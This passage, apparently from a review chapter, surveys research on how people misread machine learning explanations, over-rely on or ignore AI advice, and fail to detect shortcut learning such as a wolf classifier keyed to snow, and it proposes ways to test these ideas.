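Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied people who build machine learning systems for a living. Such people's training covers much of what the charts leave out, so it might be expected to prevent these mistakes. The researchers first watched 11 data scientists and machine learning practitioners at a large technology company examine a system that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant used one of two publicly available tools, SHAP or InterpretML. InterpretML displays a generalised additive model (GAM), which is easier to read because it adds up a separate curve for each feature.

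The researchers built six common problems into the task. For example, they replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, which produced a conspicuous spike in the predictions at 38. Only four of the 11 participants showed any suspicion of the spike. One saw it, could not think of a reason for it, and accepted it because the chart showed it so clearly. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

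Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience and gave them a tutorial on the tool. Only 5.6% accurately described what the score on the charts represented for local explanations, and 1.9% did so for global ones. About half did not understand the score at all, and many of these mistook it for the system's prediction or for the correct answer in the data. Without knowing what the score represents, a reader of a SHAP chart cannot tell what a contribution of −8 means.

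For about half of the participants, the researchers had also rearranged the feature names on the charts so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the system was reasonable, but no less confident that the explanations were. Across all groups, about two-thirds of people rated the system as more ready than not for deployment, and rearranging the names made no significant difference to this.

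People who had worked with machine learning for longer read values from the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the system. But one participant with four years of experience found nothing wrong with the rearranged charts, while another with only two months was worried by the spike in the late thirties. Participants who felt sure of their understanding also tended to read the charts better. Participants read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, and with less effort.

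These practitioners mostly missed faults in the data or misunderstood the scale of a chart, whereas the nine non-experts in the credit interviews drew conclusions that a chart could not support. Both groups accepted a plausible reading without checking what the chart was designed to measure. Some practitioners did so partly because they assumed that popular tools were sound.

### Users' biases and hidden limits

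Researchers have attributed these mistakes to users, who overestimate their own understanding, look for confirmation of what they already think and prefer simple stories. Researchers have also attributed them to the explanations, which omit the details that determine when they apply.

The interviews give some support to the second account. All nine participants ranked features by ICE curves, an inference the curves don't justify, but only one misused the counterfactual to predict the effect of a higher value. General overconfidence would not produce such different results in the same people. Their inferences clearly depended on what each explanation showed and which question they had in mind.

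Yet hidden limits cannot explain why people interpret the same chart differently. Four participants used the feature importance chart to predict the effect of a change, and five did not. In the experiment with 200 people, those with more education were slightly better at recognising what an explanation did not tell them. Hidden limits also cannot explain why the participant who misused ICE curves treated a second chart as confirmation, which is a clear case of confirmation bias.

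Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi attribute the problem to the interaction between hidden limits and the user's biases. They think the limits determine when an assumption matters, and the biases influence which assumption the user makes. This fits the evidence better than either account alone, but it doesn't explain why people make an assumption at all when they could say that they don't know. If they are right, pointing out the limits should help, and it did help partly in an experiment with 316 people that they ran after the interviews.

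Sevastjanova and El-Assady, in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, also argue that explanations of language models must be accurate and complete and must take account of what the user already believes. People have used language all their lives but rarely think about how they do it, so they readily fill gaps in an explanation with their own understanding of language, although the system may process text quite differently. This is a position paper without an experiment, but its argument resembles the finding that people project their own reasons onto image classifiers.

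Its demand for completeness is harder to defend. In the experiment by Xuan, Small and colleagues, the "model architecture" explanation showed participants the whole equation or decision tree. Participants were right only half of the time about statements that this explanation settled, and they rated it the hardest of the four explanations to understand. Users who cannot work through a complete explanation still have to guess, and systems with millions of adjustable numbers would be far harder to work through than these models.

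## Whether confidence in a familiar domain makes gap-filling worse

People who fill a gap in an explanation can most easily draw on what they already know about the task. So people who know a task well, and are confident that they do, could be the most likely to make unsupported assumptions about a system that performs it.

This hypothesis has four steps:

1. Someone who is good at a task has a ready account of how to do it.
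2. When she meets a system that does the same task without revealing how, she quickly uses that account to explain the system.
3. The account has served her well, so it feels like knowledge and not like a guess.
4. She therefore sees no reason to find out more about the system.

The sheep farmer can tell a sheep from a goat by the tail, which usually hangs down on a sheep and stands up on a goat. She may assume that the classifier looks at tails too, and never wonder whether it relies on the grass. Someone who has always lived in a city has no such method to assume the classifier shares, and might ask how it works. It is just as plausible that the farmer's knowledge helps her, because she notices when the classifier is wrong and each mistake gives her a reason to ask questions. The city-dweller may not notice the mistakes.

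Researchers have tested parts of this chain using domain self-efficacy, the belief that one can do the task, and three measures easily confused with it. In most of these experiments, confidence is how sure people are of a particular answer. Familiarity is how well they know the material, or say they do. Expertise is actual skill or training.

### Claiming to know too much

The best evidence that familiarity with a subject makes guesses feel like knowledge comes from psychology experiments unrelated to AI. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning asked people how much they knew about a subject, such as personal finance, and how familiar they were with a list of terms, some of which the researchers had invented. People who considered themselves knowledgeable claimed to recognise more of the invented terms, whatever their actual knowledge. Warning participants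 about the invented terms did not weaken this relationship, so they were probably not trying to impress the researchers.

In the last experiment, some participants took an easy geography quiz, which raised their opinion of their own knowledge. They then claimed to recognise more places that do not exist than other participants did. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the researchers changed how much people thought they knew, rather than only measuring it.

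In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Fisher and Keil measured expertise by what people had studied. They asked participants to rate how well they could explain various topics and then to write the explanations, much as Rozenblit and Keil had done. People with more education judged their understanding of everyday topics fairly accurately, but they overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own college major. Fisher and Keil argue that this happens because graduates do not realise how much detail they have forgotten.

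Both sets of experiments concern what people know about their own subject. A farmer can overrate her knowledge of sheep without assuming anything about a program that classifies sheep, so we need separate evidence to show that overconfidence about a subject affects what people assume about a machine.

### Confident people and the advice they ignore

Most research on confidence and AI measures reliance, meaning how far people follow a system's output. *I Can Do Better than Your AI* (Schaffer and colleagues, 2019) used a game called the Diner's Dilemma, in which people who will split a restaurant bill each choose between a cheap dish and an expensive one, with advice from an intelligent assistant. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports that players in that study who considered themselves very familiar with this kind of task expressed more trust in the assistant but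 relied on it less. Confident users' stated trust in a system may therefore be a poor guide to whether they use it.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju then ran their own experiment, in which 249 people answered multiple-choice questions about logical arguments. For each question, participants chose an answer, saw the system's answer and could then change their own. The system was right on four questions out of six. After the first six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right, and 101 guessed too high.

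| Estimate of own score | Final answers that matched the system's | Switched to the system's answer after disagreeing | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 70% | 50% | 72% |
| Accurate | 69% | 53% | 61% |
| Too high | 59% | 32% | 45% |

The researchers conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI, but some of this pattern follows from how they measured overestimation. Participants estimated their score after receiving advice, and the researchers compared this estimate with a score that the advice could also affect. Suppose two people would each get three questions right alone, and both estimate that they got four. One accepts a piece of good advice and gets four, so she counts as accurate. The other ignores it and gets three, so he counts as overestimating himself. They gave the same estimate and differed only in whether they took the advice.

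If people ignore good advice because they overestimate themselves, correcting the estimate should help. Some participants worked through four practice questions that revealed the right answers and explained their mistakes. Among those who had misjudged their score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But the people who had overestimated themselves switched to the system's answer only slightly more often than before (36% of the time against 31%), and the difference was not statistically significant. They did choose the right answer more often after disagreeing with the system (41% against 27%), although this result missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, found that for single predictions, people used advice less appropriately when their confidence did not match whether they were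 right.

Ignoring advice is also different from gap-filling, so low reliance on a system is weak evidence of a wrong mental model. A person can reject a system's answer because she trusts her own, without holding any belief about how the system works. Someone else may follow every recommendation because she assumes that the system reasons as she does.

### What people believe about their own ability

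*Believing vs. Achieving* (Spitzer and Holstein, 2026) measured domain self-efficacy itself, using an established scale. The study asked 240 people in the United States to use a person's age, education, occupation and working hours to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first rated how capable they and an AI system were of doing this. Then, for each of 12 cases, they rated how well suited they and the system were to that case, and decided whether to judge it themselves or hand it to the system. They saw neither the system's answers nor the correct ones.

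Average self-efficacy in the four groups ranged from 72% to 80%, although the participants rated their familiarity with the task at only 2.5 out of 6. People can evidently feel capable of a task they hardly know, so we can infer little about their familiarity from their self-efficacy, or the reverse.

Three of the groups could consult charts, which showed one group how income varied in the data, another how accurate the system was for different kinds of people, and the third both. In every group, people who felt more capable in general also rated themselves more highly on individual cases, and the charts did not noticeably weaken this connection. Beliefs about the system were easier to shift, since people with both kinds of chart were less influenced by their first opinion of the system when they rated it case by case.

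Without charts, people rated the system about 10 percentage points higher on individual cases than they had in general. Charts of its accuracy reduced the difference to 3 points, which was no longer statistically significant. But among people who saw both the accuracy charts and the income charts, the difference was 8.5 points. If accuracy information corrects people's optimism about a system, it is unclear why adding the income charts should bring it back.

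When participants rated their ability higher for a case than they had in general, they were more likely to keep it rather than delegate it to the system. The combined results of person and system were worse on such cases, so feeling especially capable was a poor reason to keep one. The study was exploratory and measured decisions to delegate, not beliefs about how the system worked. Its design suggests a way to test the last step of the hypothesis, that confidence stops people from looking for more information. Participants could reopen their charts at any time by clicking a button, so if that step is right, those with high self-efficacy should click less.

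### Using one's own answers as the answer key

People who do not know how well a system performs can still compare its answers with their own. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people do this when they feel sure of their own answers. Participants read 22 facts about a real speed date, such as the two people's ages and how attractive one found the other, and predicted whether that person wanted to meet again. They then saw a system's prediction and gave a final answer.

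To find out which dates people feel sure about, the researchers asked 315 other people to make predictions about a pool of 214 dates and rate their confidence. They treated roughly the top quarter as high-confidence dates and the bottom quarter as low-confidence ones. Because the measure is other people's average confidence about each date, it does not show how capable any participant felt.

In the first experiment, 301 people judged 20 high-confidence dates and then 10 low-confidence ones. At least 80% of the earlier group had given the same answer on each of the first 20, but that answer was wrong for six of the dates. The researchers created predictions for three systems that were equally accurate but agreed with the majority to different degrees.

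| First 20 dates | Low agreement | Medium agreement | High agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that matched the majority's | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| Correct predictions | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Majority mistakes that the system repeated | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Average match with participants' own answers | 45% | 67% | 90% |

The low-agreement system could have helped participants most, because it was right on all six dates that most people got wrong, while the high-agreement system made the same six mistakes. Participants could not know this because they never learned which answers were correct.

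On the last 10 dates, all three systems made identical predictions. Even so, people who had seen high agreement followed the system more than people who had seen low agreement, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation in how often their final answers matched the system's (*d* = 0.34), and about half a standard deviation in how often they gave up their own answer after disagreeing with it (*d* = 0.49).

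High agreement also led people to consider the system more accurate, competent and reliable, and to say more often that they understood how it would help them with their predictions. Participants had learned nothing about how any of the systems worked, so agreement alone seems to have produced this feeling of understanding. But a person could say they understood how the system would help without having any theory of how it made its predictions.

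The second experiment used the same dates with 466 new people, and systems that agreed with the majority on 50% or 80% of the first 20. Before the last 10, participants learned that their system had been right on either 50% or 80% of the earlier dates. This accuracy figure affected how much they followed the system (*d* = 0.39 for matching answers and 0.32 for switching), while the earlier level of agreement no longer had a clear effect. The figure had less effect on their impressions. Among those who learned that their system was 80% accurate, people who had seen high agreement still considered it more competent, reliable and understandable.

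Lu and Yin suggest that people may doubt themselves when they learn that a system they often disagreed with is accurate. In the 80% groups, people who had seen low agreement switched to the system's answer somewhat more often than those who had seen high agreement, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The third experiment gave 402 people no information about the system's accuracy and varied how confident they were when they agreed with it and when they disagreed. Disagreeing with the system on dates they felt confident about made people rely on it less only if they had otherwise agreed with it on dates they also felt confident about (*d* of about 0.28). When they had agreed with it on low-confidence dates, confident disagreement made no detectable difference. The researchers worry that people who feel unsure of their own judgment may miss a warning sign.

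This last result is less secure than the others. The groups agreed with their systems to different degrees, so the researchers analysed only the 308 people who had agreed on no more than eight of the first 12 dates. Because group assignment affected how often people agreed, selecting participants by agreement can undo some of the balance that random assignment creates.

People can reasonably check a system against their own confident answers if those answers are usually right. But they will miss any mistakes they share with the system. For example, some breeds of sheep have short hair and look rather like goats. If a farmer and a classifier both take them for goats, she will count the classifier's mistakes as correct answers.

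Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, found a much weaker effect of agreement. Their 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again within three years. For 10 hard cases, the researchers switched between two equally accurate models so that the prediction shown matched the participant's own in one, five or nine cases. The number of matches had little effect on how far participants followed the system afterwards.

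The results may differ because Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on cases where people were unsure. People who doubt their own answers have little reason to judge a system by them. But the participants also saw the predicted probabilities and knew that the system was well calibrated, which may have given them a better way to judge it. The experiment had 18 versions, with about 27 people in each, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

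Agreement with the system made participants more confident in themselves, but only among those who never learned the outcomes. In that group, people whose answers matched the system's on five hard cases rated their own ability to predict 0.38 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people whose answers matched on one. Confidence can therefore result from working with a system that agrees with you, so a link between confidence and a favourable view of a system does not show which came first.

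### When knowing the task helps

Familiarity with a task makes a system's mistakes easier to see. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) showed 96 native English speakers a classifier's labels for handwritten digits, half of them ordinary Arabic numerals and half in Kannada, an Indian script. Participants first saw a typical example of each digit. Each label then came with three similar digits from the training data as an explanation. The classifier had mislabelled nine of the 21 digits in each script.

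Participants recognised 77% of the mistakes on familiar digits but only 43% on unfamiliar ones. They recognised nearly all of the correct labels in the familiar script and 90% in the unfamiliar one. They spent about 15 seconds on each mistake in either script, so they do not seem to have compensated for unfamiliarity by looking longer. They also did not trust the system less when judging the script they could not read.

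That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who can't readily explain a task are more inclined to question a system. Here, their lack of knowledge kept them from noticing the mistakes, and their trust did not change. Ford and Keane describe their experiment as a study of expertise, but they varied the familiarity of the material and did not measure how capable participants felt.

The earlier studies that Ford and Keane summarise had mixed results. In an experiment by Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), domain experts trusted a system less if they saw its errors first, while novices overestimated its accuracy even after seeing several errors. But Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2021) found that explanations increased trust among domain experts and not among non-experts. Ford and Keane suggest that experts add their own knowledge to explanations. This would be the kind of gap-filling the hypothesis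 predicts, but trust ratings don't measure what the experts added or whether it was true.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people how familiar they were with individual questions. The 125 participants had finished high school and judged a language model's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong. Before seeing each answer, they said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time or could not solve the problem. Five groups saw different kinds of explanation. The table shows false trust, the percentage of answers people accepted that were wrong.

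| Familiarity with the problem | Answer only | Full reasoning text | Summary of the reasoning | Argument for the answer | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know it immediately | 29% | 33% | 21% | 33% | 29% |
| Might solve it with time | 51% | 41% | 45% | 37% | 36% |
| Cannot solve it | 54% | 44% | 48% | 54% | 46% |

In every group, false trust was lowest when people thought they knew the solution. People who saw only an answer judged 80% of answers correctly on problems they said they knew, compared with 47% on the others. Saying "I know this" about a problem is close to self-efficacy for that problem, so this is good evidence that people who feel able to do a task are often better at checking a system's work.

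However, the comparison is not entirely fair. Only participants who said they knew a solution had to write it down before seeing the model's answer. Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier research in which answering first made people less likely to accept wrong advice, so writing the solution down may explain part of the difference. The problems were also meant to be too hard for the participants, and the top row probably rests on few answers.

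Both experiments test whether people can recognise a wrong answer, which is a different skill from knowing how the system produced it. The people who sorted baseball pictures almost perfectly were still poor at predicting how a classifier would sort them. But background knowledge can improve a mental model, as experience of gaming or engineering seemed to do in the tank game. The kind of knowledge seems to matter. People who play computer games know something about how game-playing programs behave, but a farmer can know a lot about sheep without knowing anything about how a classifier learns from photographs.

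### The missing measurement

None of these experiments measured both how capable people felt at a task and whether they made unsupported assumptions about how a system does it.

| Experiment | What it measured about people | What it measured as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning | Self-rated knowledge | Claims to know invented terms |
| Fisher and Keil | Expertise, by field of study | Overrated ability to explain |
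| Schaffer and colleagues | Self-rated familiarity | Trust and reliance |
| He, Kuiper and Gadiraju | Estimated score against actual score | Reliance |
| Lu and Yin | Other people's confidence in each case | Reliance and impressions of the system |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Agreement with the system | Reliance and confidence in oneself |
| Spitzer and Holstein | Domain self-efficacy | Delegation and its results |
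| Ford and Keane | Familiarity of the material | Recognising mistakes |
| Palod and colleagues | Self-rated familiarity with each problem | Recognising wrong answers |

The hypothesis therefore rests on inference from related measures, and two experiments that come closer to testing it offer no support. *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) describes 38 people who tried software that builds machine learning models automatically. Twenty-four of them were specialists in the subject of the data, such as botany or counter-terrorism. Neither being a specialist nor a score that the researchers called self-efficacy helped predict how well people felt they could explain how the software reached its results. The score combined how skilled people thought they were with data and with numbers, so it was closer to AI self-efficacy than to domain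 self-efficacy. With only 38 people, the analysis could also have missed a real effect.

In the other experiment, Bonezzi and colleagues made people feel they better understood how they themselves judged prisoners, but their sense of understanding an algorithm did not change. If familiarity with a task makes people feel they understand any system that performs it, their ratings for the algorithm should have risen too. The result does not rule out gap-filling, because people may project their own choices onto a system without feeling they understand it.

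A direct test could combine existing methods. Researchers could use an easy or a hard quiz to change how capable people feel without changing what they know, as Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning did with geography. They could then show everyone the same partial explanation of a system, ask about things it leaves open, and count how many people answer when they should say they cannot tell. They could also offer more information and record who opens it. The hypothesis predicts that farmers who have just done well in an easy quiz about sheep will be more likely to say the classifier looks at tails and less likely to ask to see the photographs it was trained on.

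## How an assumption stops users asking what was learned

If the farmer assumes that her classifier relies on tails, she may never ask to see its training photographs, for at least three reasons. She may not notice that anything is missing, because she thinks she already knows what the classifier learned. She may have doubts but never come across a photograph that would settle them. Or she may want to know what it learned but have no way to find out.

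These cases look alike from the outside because the user keeps using the system and asks nothing. Researchers have studied them mainly with systems they know rely on a shortcut, so they can be sure that the natural assumption about what the system learned is wrong.

### No test case

The best-known example is a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Suppose a user thinks such a system could have learned to recognize either the animal or the snow, and that either version would identify its cue correctly 95% of the time (an invented figure). In ordinary photographs, wolves stand in snow and huskies do not, so both versions would label 95% of them correctly.

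Bayes' rule is simplest here in the form of odds:

new odds = old odds × P(result | learned the animal) / P(result | learned the snow)

A correct answer on an ordinary photograph has a probability of 0.95 under both ideas, so even twenty correct answers leave the odds unchanged. Twenty correct answers do show that the system is accurate on ordinary photographs, since one that guessed at random would get them all right only about once in a million tries. The user has good reason to trust the system's accuracy, but she can easily mistake that accuracy for evidence about how the system works. People who judge a system by how often it agrees with them, as Lu and Yin's participants did, are mostly counting answers of this kind.

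A picture of a husky in snow helps show whether the system has learned the animal or the snow. A system that had learned the animal would misclassify the picture with probability 0.05, and one that had learned the snow would do so with probability 0.95. One error therefore divides the odds that the system has learned the animal by 19. The table shows what two users would estimate as the probability that it has learned the animal.

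| | Began at 9 to 1 for the animal | Began at 99 to 1 for the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Before any answers | 90% | 99% |
| After 20 correct answers on ordinary photographs | 90% | 99% |
| After one error on a husky in snow | 32% | 84% |
| After a second such error | 2% | 22% |

The user who began at 99 to 1 gives the error the same weight as the other user does, but she had so little doubt that her assumption is still the more likely one, at 84%. If she stops checking there, she will never see the second error. A correct answer on a husky in snow would have been just as informative, because it would have multiplied the odds for the animal by 19.

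In practice, an error may count for less than this. If the user decides that this husky looks so much like a wolf that even a system which had learned the animal would get it wrong 30% of the time, the error divides the odds that the system learned the animal by only about 3. A user who began with odds of 9 to 1 would still think it 74% likely that the system had learned the animal. A user who has never thought of the snow cannot make this calculation, because she has no other explanation that the error could support.

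Researchers who look for shortcuts use the same logic. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, concentrates on examples where the suspicious cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. For the wolf classifier, the quantity of interest would be:

r_present = P(system answers "wolf" | snow in the picture, animal is not a wolf)

If this rate is significantly higher than the rate for pictures without snow, the classifier probably relies on snow. A user could run the same test, but like the sheep farmer trying pictures from the same places, she will rarely come across the photographs she needs.

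### The wolf and husky experiment

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used 20 training photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

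The researchers showed ten of the algorithm's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight answers were right. The two wrong answers were for photographs of a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told huskies from wolves. They then saw the same photographs with explanations of which parts had influenced each answer, and answered the questions again.

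| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This experiment is famous for the effect of the explanations, but the students' earlier answers, in the first column, are better evidence of why people don't ask. The students had both of the telling photographs in a set of only ten. They knew from their courses that classifiers can pick up the wrong cue, and the researchers asked them directly how this one worked. Even so, 15 of the 27 did not mention the background, and those who did were also considering other patterns. In the illustration above, two such errors would reduce a 90% belief in "the animal" to 2%, but many of the students probably had no other idea for the errors to support until the explanations gave them one.

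The size of the improvement is less certain. Every student saw the explanations second, so some may have noticed the snow only because they looked again, and the study had no comparison group to rule this out. The students also had some expertise.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) describes a larger version that addressed both problems. Its 242 participants came from an online work platform, and each saw only one kind of explanation or none. In each of three rounds, they studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new ones. The researchers balanced the photographs so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Someone who always predicted the correct animal would score about 50%, while someone who had noticed the role of the background could score close to 100%.

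People who saw no explanations scored 56%, 66% and 63% in the three tests. By the end, they had studied 15 answers, about half of them wrong, but were still much closer to guessing than to knowing the rule. Those who saw the most helpful of six types of explanation, a heat map called Grad-CAM, scored 78%, 86% and 84%, although they saw no explanations during the tests. A heat map unrelated to the classifier did not help, so the benefit did not come just from having something extra to look at.

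These participants had plenty of test cases, so a lack of them cannot be the only obstacle. But heat maps seem to help mainly when the shortcut is easy to see and name. In the same research, another group tried to predict how a classifier would label photographs of two kinds of fox, and none of the six types of explanation raised their scores above those of people who saw no explanation.

*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) suggests that people who cannot learn a system's behaviour from what they see fall back on their own beliefs about the right answer. It therefore recommends testing explanations on poor systems, whose answers differ from what people believe.

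### No felt gap

An explanation can also make a user feel that there is nothing left to ask. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) studied systems that answer questions about pictures and explain their answers in words. The systems had learned from colour pictures, but the researchers gave them some pictures in greyscale. They used only questions that a system answered correctly in colour and wrongly in greyscale, so they could attribute each mistake to the missing colour. Participants always saw the pictures in colour and did not know about the change.

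Eighty people saw only the answers and another 80 also saw the explanations. For each answer, both groups rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that the system could recognise colours, shapes and materials, understood the scene, and was competent overall. The table shows ratings of the greyscale answers, averaged over the four combinations of system and picture collection.

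| Ability | Answers only | Answers with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising colours | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Recognising shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Recognising materials | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Understanding the scene | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Overall competence | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Explanations raised the ratings of every ability, including the one the researchers had disabled, and their wording may explain why. One system was asked to name the season in a summer photograph and answered "fall", "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". The image it received had no green in it, but systems like this can often guess a colour from the question or from the rest of the picture. To a participant who sees green trees in the photograph, the word "green" looks like direct evidence that the system can see colour.

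The word "illusion" is a little strong for these results. All the average ratings stayed below the middle of the scale, so participants could tell that something was wrong with the answers. Even without explanations, they rated colour recognition slightly below the other specific abilities. The difference was slightly larger with explanations. The explanations may therefore have helped participants a little in locating the fault, while making the system look better in general.

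Participants also saw answers from different systems, with and without colour, mixed together. This prevented them from getting used to one system, but it means the experiment measured their impressions of single answers. People who used one faulty system for weeks might notice that its mistakes had colour in common, or they might get used to its explanations and stop reading them closely.

### People who train systems themselves

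People who build a system for their own use choose its data, so they might be expected to wonder what it has learned from that data. *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models* (Yang, Suh and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 14 such people, including an artist, a botanist and several software engineers. None had a degree in machine learning, statistics, mathematics or artificial intelligence. The paper also draws on interviews with ten professional consultants whom some of these people had hired, and on 98 survey responses from other non-experts.

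None of the non-experts interviewed expressed doubt that their models were valid, and they trusted the results more than their consultants did. Almost all treated percentage accuracy as the only measure of success and considered the work finished once the accuracy was good enough. The consultants described several checks that the non-experts left out.

| What to check | Non-experts | Consultants |
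|---|---|---|
| The data | Did not use charts or summary statistics to understand them | Set minimum standards of quality before training |
| What each part contributes | Added more data or features, and never removed a feature to see what happened | Began with a simple model and added one part at a time |
| New cases | Did not raise the question of how the model would do on data it had not seen | Watched new data and results for weeks after the system went into use |

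Removing a feature is one of the simplest ways to expose a shortcut. If the farmer cropped the grass out of her photographs and retrained the classifier, a sharp fall in accuracy would suggest that the original classifier had been using the grass. The non-experts did not try such experiments because they thought of training as a way to raise a score and expected more information to raise it.

Some people may have made checks that they did not mention, so the interviews may make it seem that they skipped more than they did. Some also did not need to know more. One developer trained a system to recognise sounds in his home, such as the "ding" of a microwave. It worked only in his home, but that was where he wanted to use it.

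Accuracy is a poor substitute for these checks if the test data contain the same shortcut as the training data. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin give an example in which a classifier had to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in a well-known collection of online discussions. The posts contained clues, such as authors' names, that would not help with posts from elsewhere. They trained one classifier on the original posts and another on posts with many of these clues removed.

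| Training data | Accuracy on other posts from the collection | Accuracy on websites about religion |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Posts with many of the clues removed | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose by accuracy on the collection would have picked the classifier that did worse on the websites.

Teaching people about testing does not necessarily change how they choose between models. Cinca, Costanza and colleagues (2025), in *What are they not telling me?*, gave 20 novices a tutorial of about two hours, in which they trained simple classifiers and learned why to test them on separate data. Most were highly educated, and all had volunteered unpaid because they wanted to learn. Fifteen could later describe a sound way to build a model from unfamiliar data on bicycle hire. They spoke thoughtfully about bias, and several pointed out that a system could pick up race or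 gender indirectly. But when they compared their own models, they simply chose the one with the highest accuracy.

Some participants proposed removing outliers (unusual cases) because they lowered the model's performance. Outliers are sometimes errors, but they can also be valid cases that the model handles badly. In the wolf example, the husky in snow would be an outlier, and a user who deleted it to improve the score would lose the one photograph that could have shown her the shortcut.

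One participant said he had not tried to understand the algorithms before choosing between them because trying each one took only a click. If it had taken an hour, he said, he might have stopped to think about whether he needed to understand what he was doing. Quick feedback usually helps learners, but here it made it seem unnecessary to ask what the model had learned.

A wrong assumption can do further damage when people teach a system one example at a time, because they choose each one according to what they think the system has already learned. A farmer who believes the classifier has learned to recognise sheep may add more photographs of difficult breeds when it needs photographs of sheep on rock. *Human Expectations and Perceptions of Learning in Machine Teaching* (2023) examines this kind of teaching by non-experts, and treats their expectations and their perceptions of the system's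 learning as factors that can affect the outcome.

### No means of finding out

A user who suspects a shortcut may still be unable to check for it. The farmer can photograph a sheep on a road and see how the classifier labels the photo, but a rejected loan applicant usually cannot send the lender a hundred invented applications. Many of the explanation tools meant to help work best for people who already know what to look for.

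In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some classifiers were sound, while others relied on an irrelevant signal the researchers had added to the training pictures. The researchers told only one of two groups of participants that there might be such signals. The table shows the median ratings.

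| What participants saw | Not told: sound classifier | Not told: flawed classifier | Told: sound classifier | Told: flawed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps of important regions | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Participants who had not been told about possible signals did not clearly reject the flawed classifiers with any type of explanation. Heat maps and concept scores each made them more doubtful, lowering their median rating from 4 to 3. Only participants who knew about the possible signals and also saw concept scores gave the flawed classifiers a median rating below 3.

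Concept scores measure how strongly an answer depends on a concept that someone has named beforehand, such as "stripes". Users can therefore use them to confirm a suspicion, but the scores are little help to a user who does not yet have one. The warning was not enough by itself either, since people who received it but saw only predictions rated the flawed classifiers higher than the sound ones.

In a separate analysis, Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps sometimes highlighted the added signal even when the classifier was not using it. A user who trusted such a map would suspect a shortcut that did not exist. The maps also did not clearly show when the classifier relied on a blurred background, which is harder to see than a label or a stripe.

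People have had similar trouble with other tools. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), people saw groups of image features that a method had automatically discovered in a system trained on artificial pictures. They struggled to interpret these groups and could not identify which attributes the system relied on. Another method, which altered pictures to change the system's answer, helped people no more than a simple display based only on the system's outputs.

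Developers and researchers have more direct tests, because they can change what goes into a system:

- They can remove the information that the task should require. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of fake news, tests whether a classifier can succeed using only the metadata that come with each article. It compares this with earlier work on judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which systems that saw only the second sentence did much better than chance. A system that succeeds without the necessary information must be using something else.
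- They can remove the suspected shortcut. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers* (2026) compares how well classifiers recognise sounds with and without a background sound that accompanied them in training. In four of five pairs, such as birdsong with wind, the classifiers did better when the background was present. They had not come to depend on a clock that accompanied barking dogs.
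- They can edit a single input. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains that if changing an irrelevant feature of a picture changes the answer, the system may have learned a shortcut.

The result for dogs and clocks shows why looking at the training data is not enough to tell what a system learned. A cue can accompany the right answer throughout training without the system coming to rely on it, so a user who spots the cue has good reason to ask whether the system relies on it but does not yet know.

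### What makes people ask

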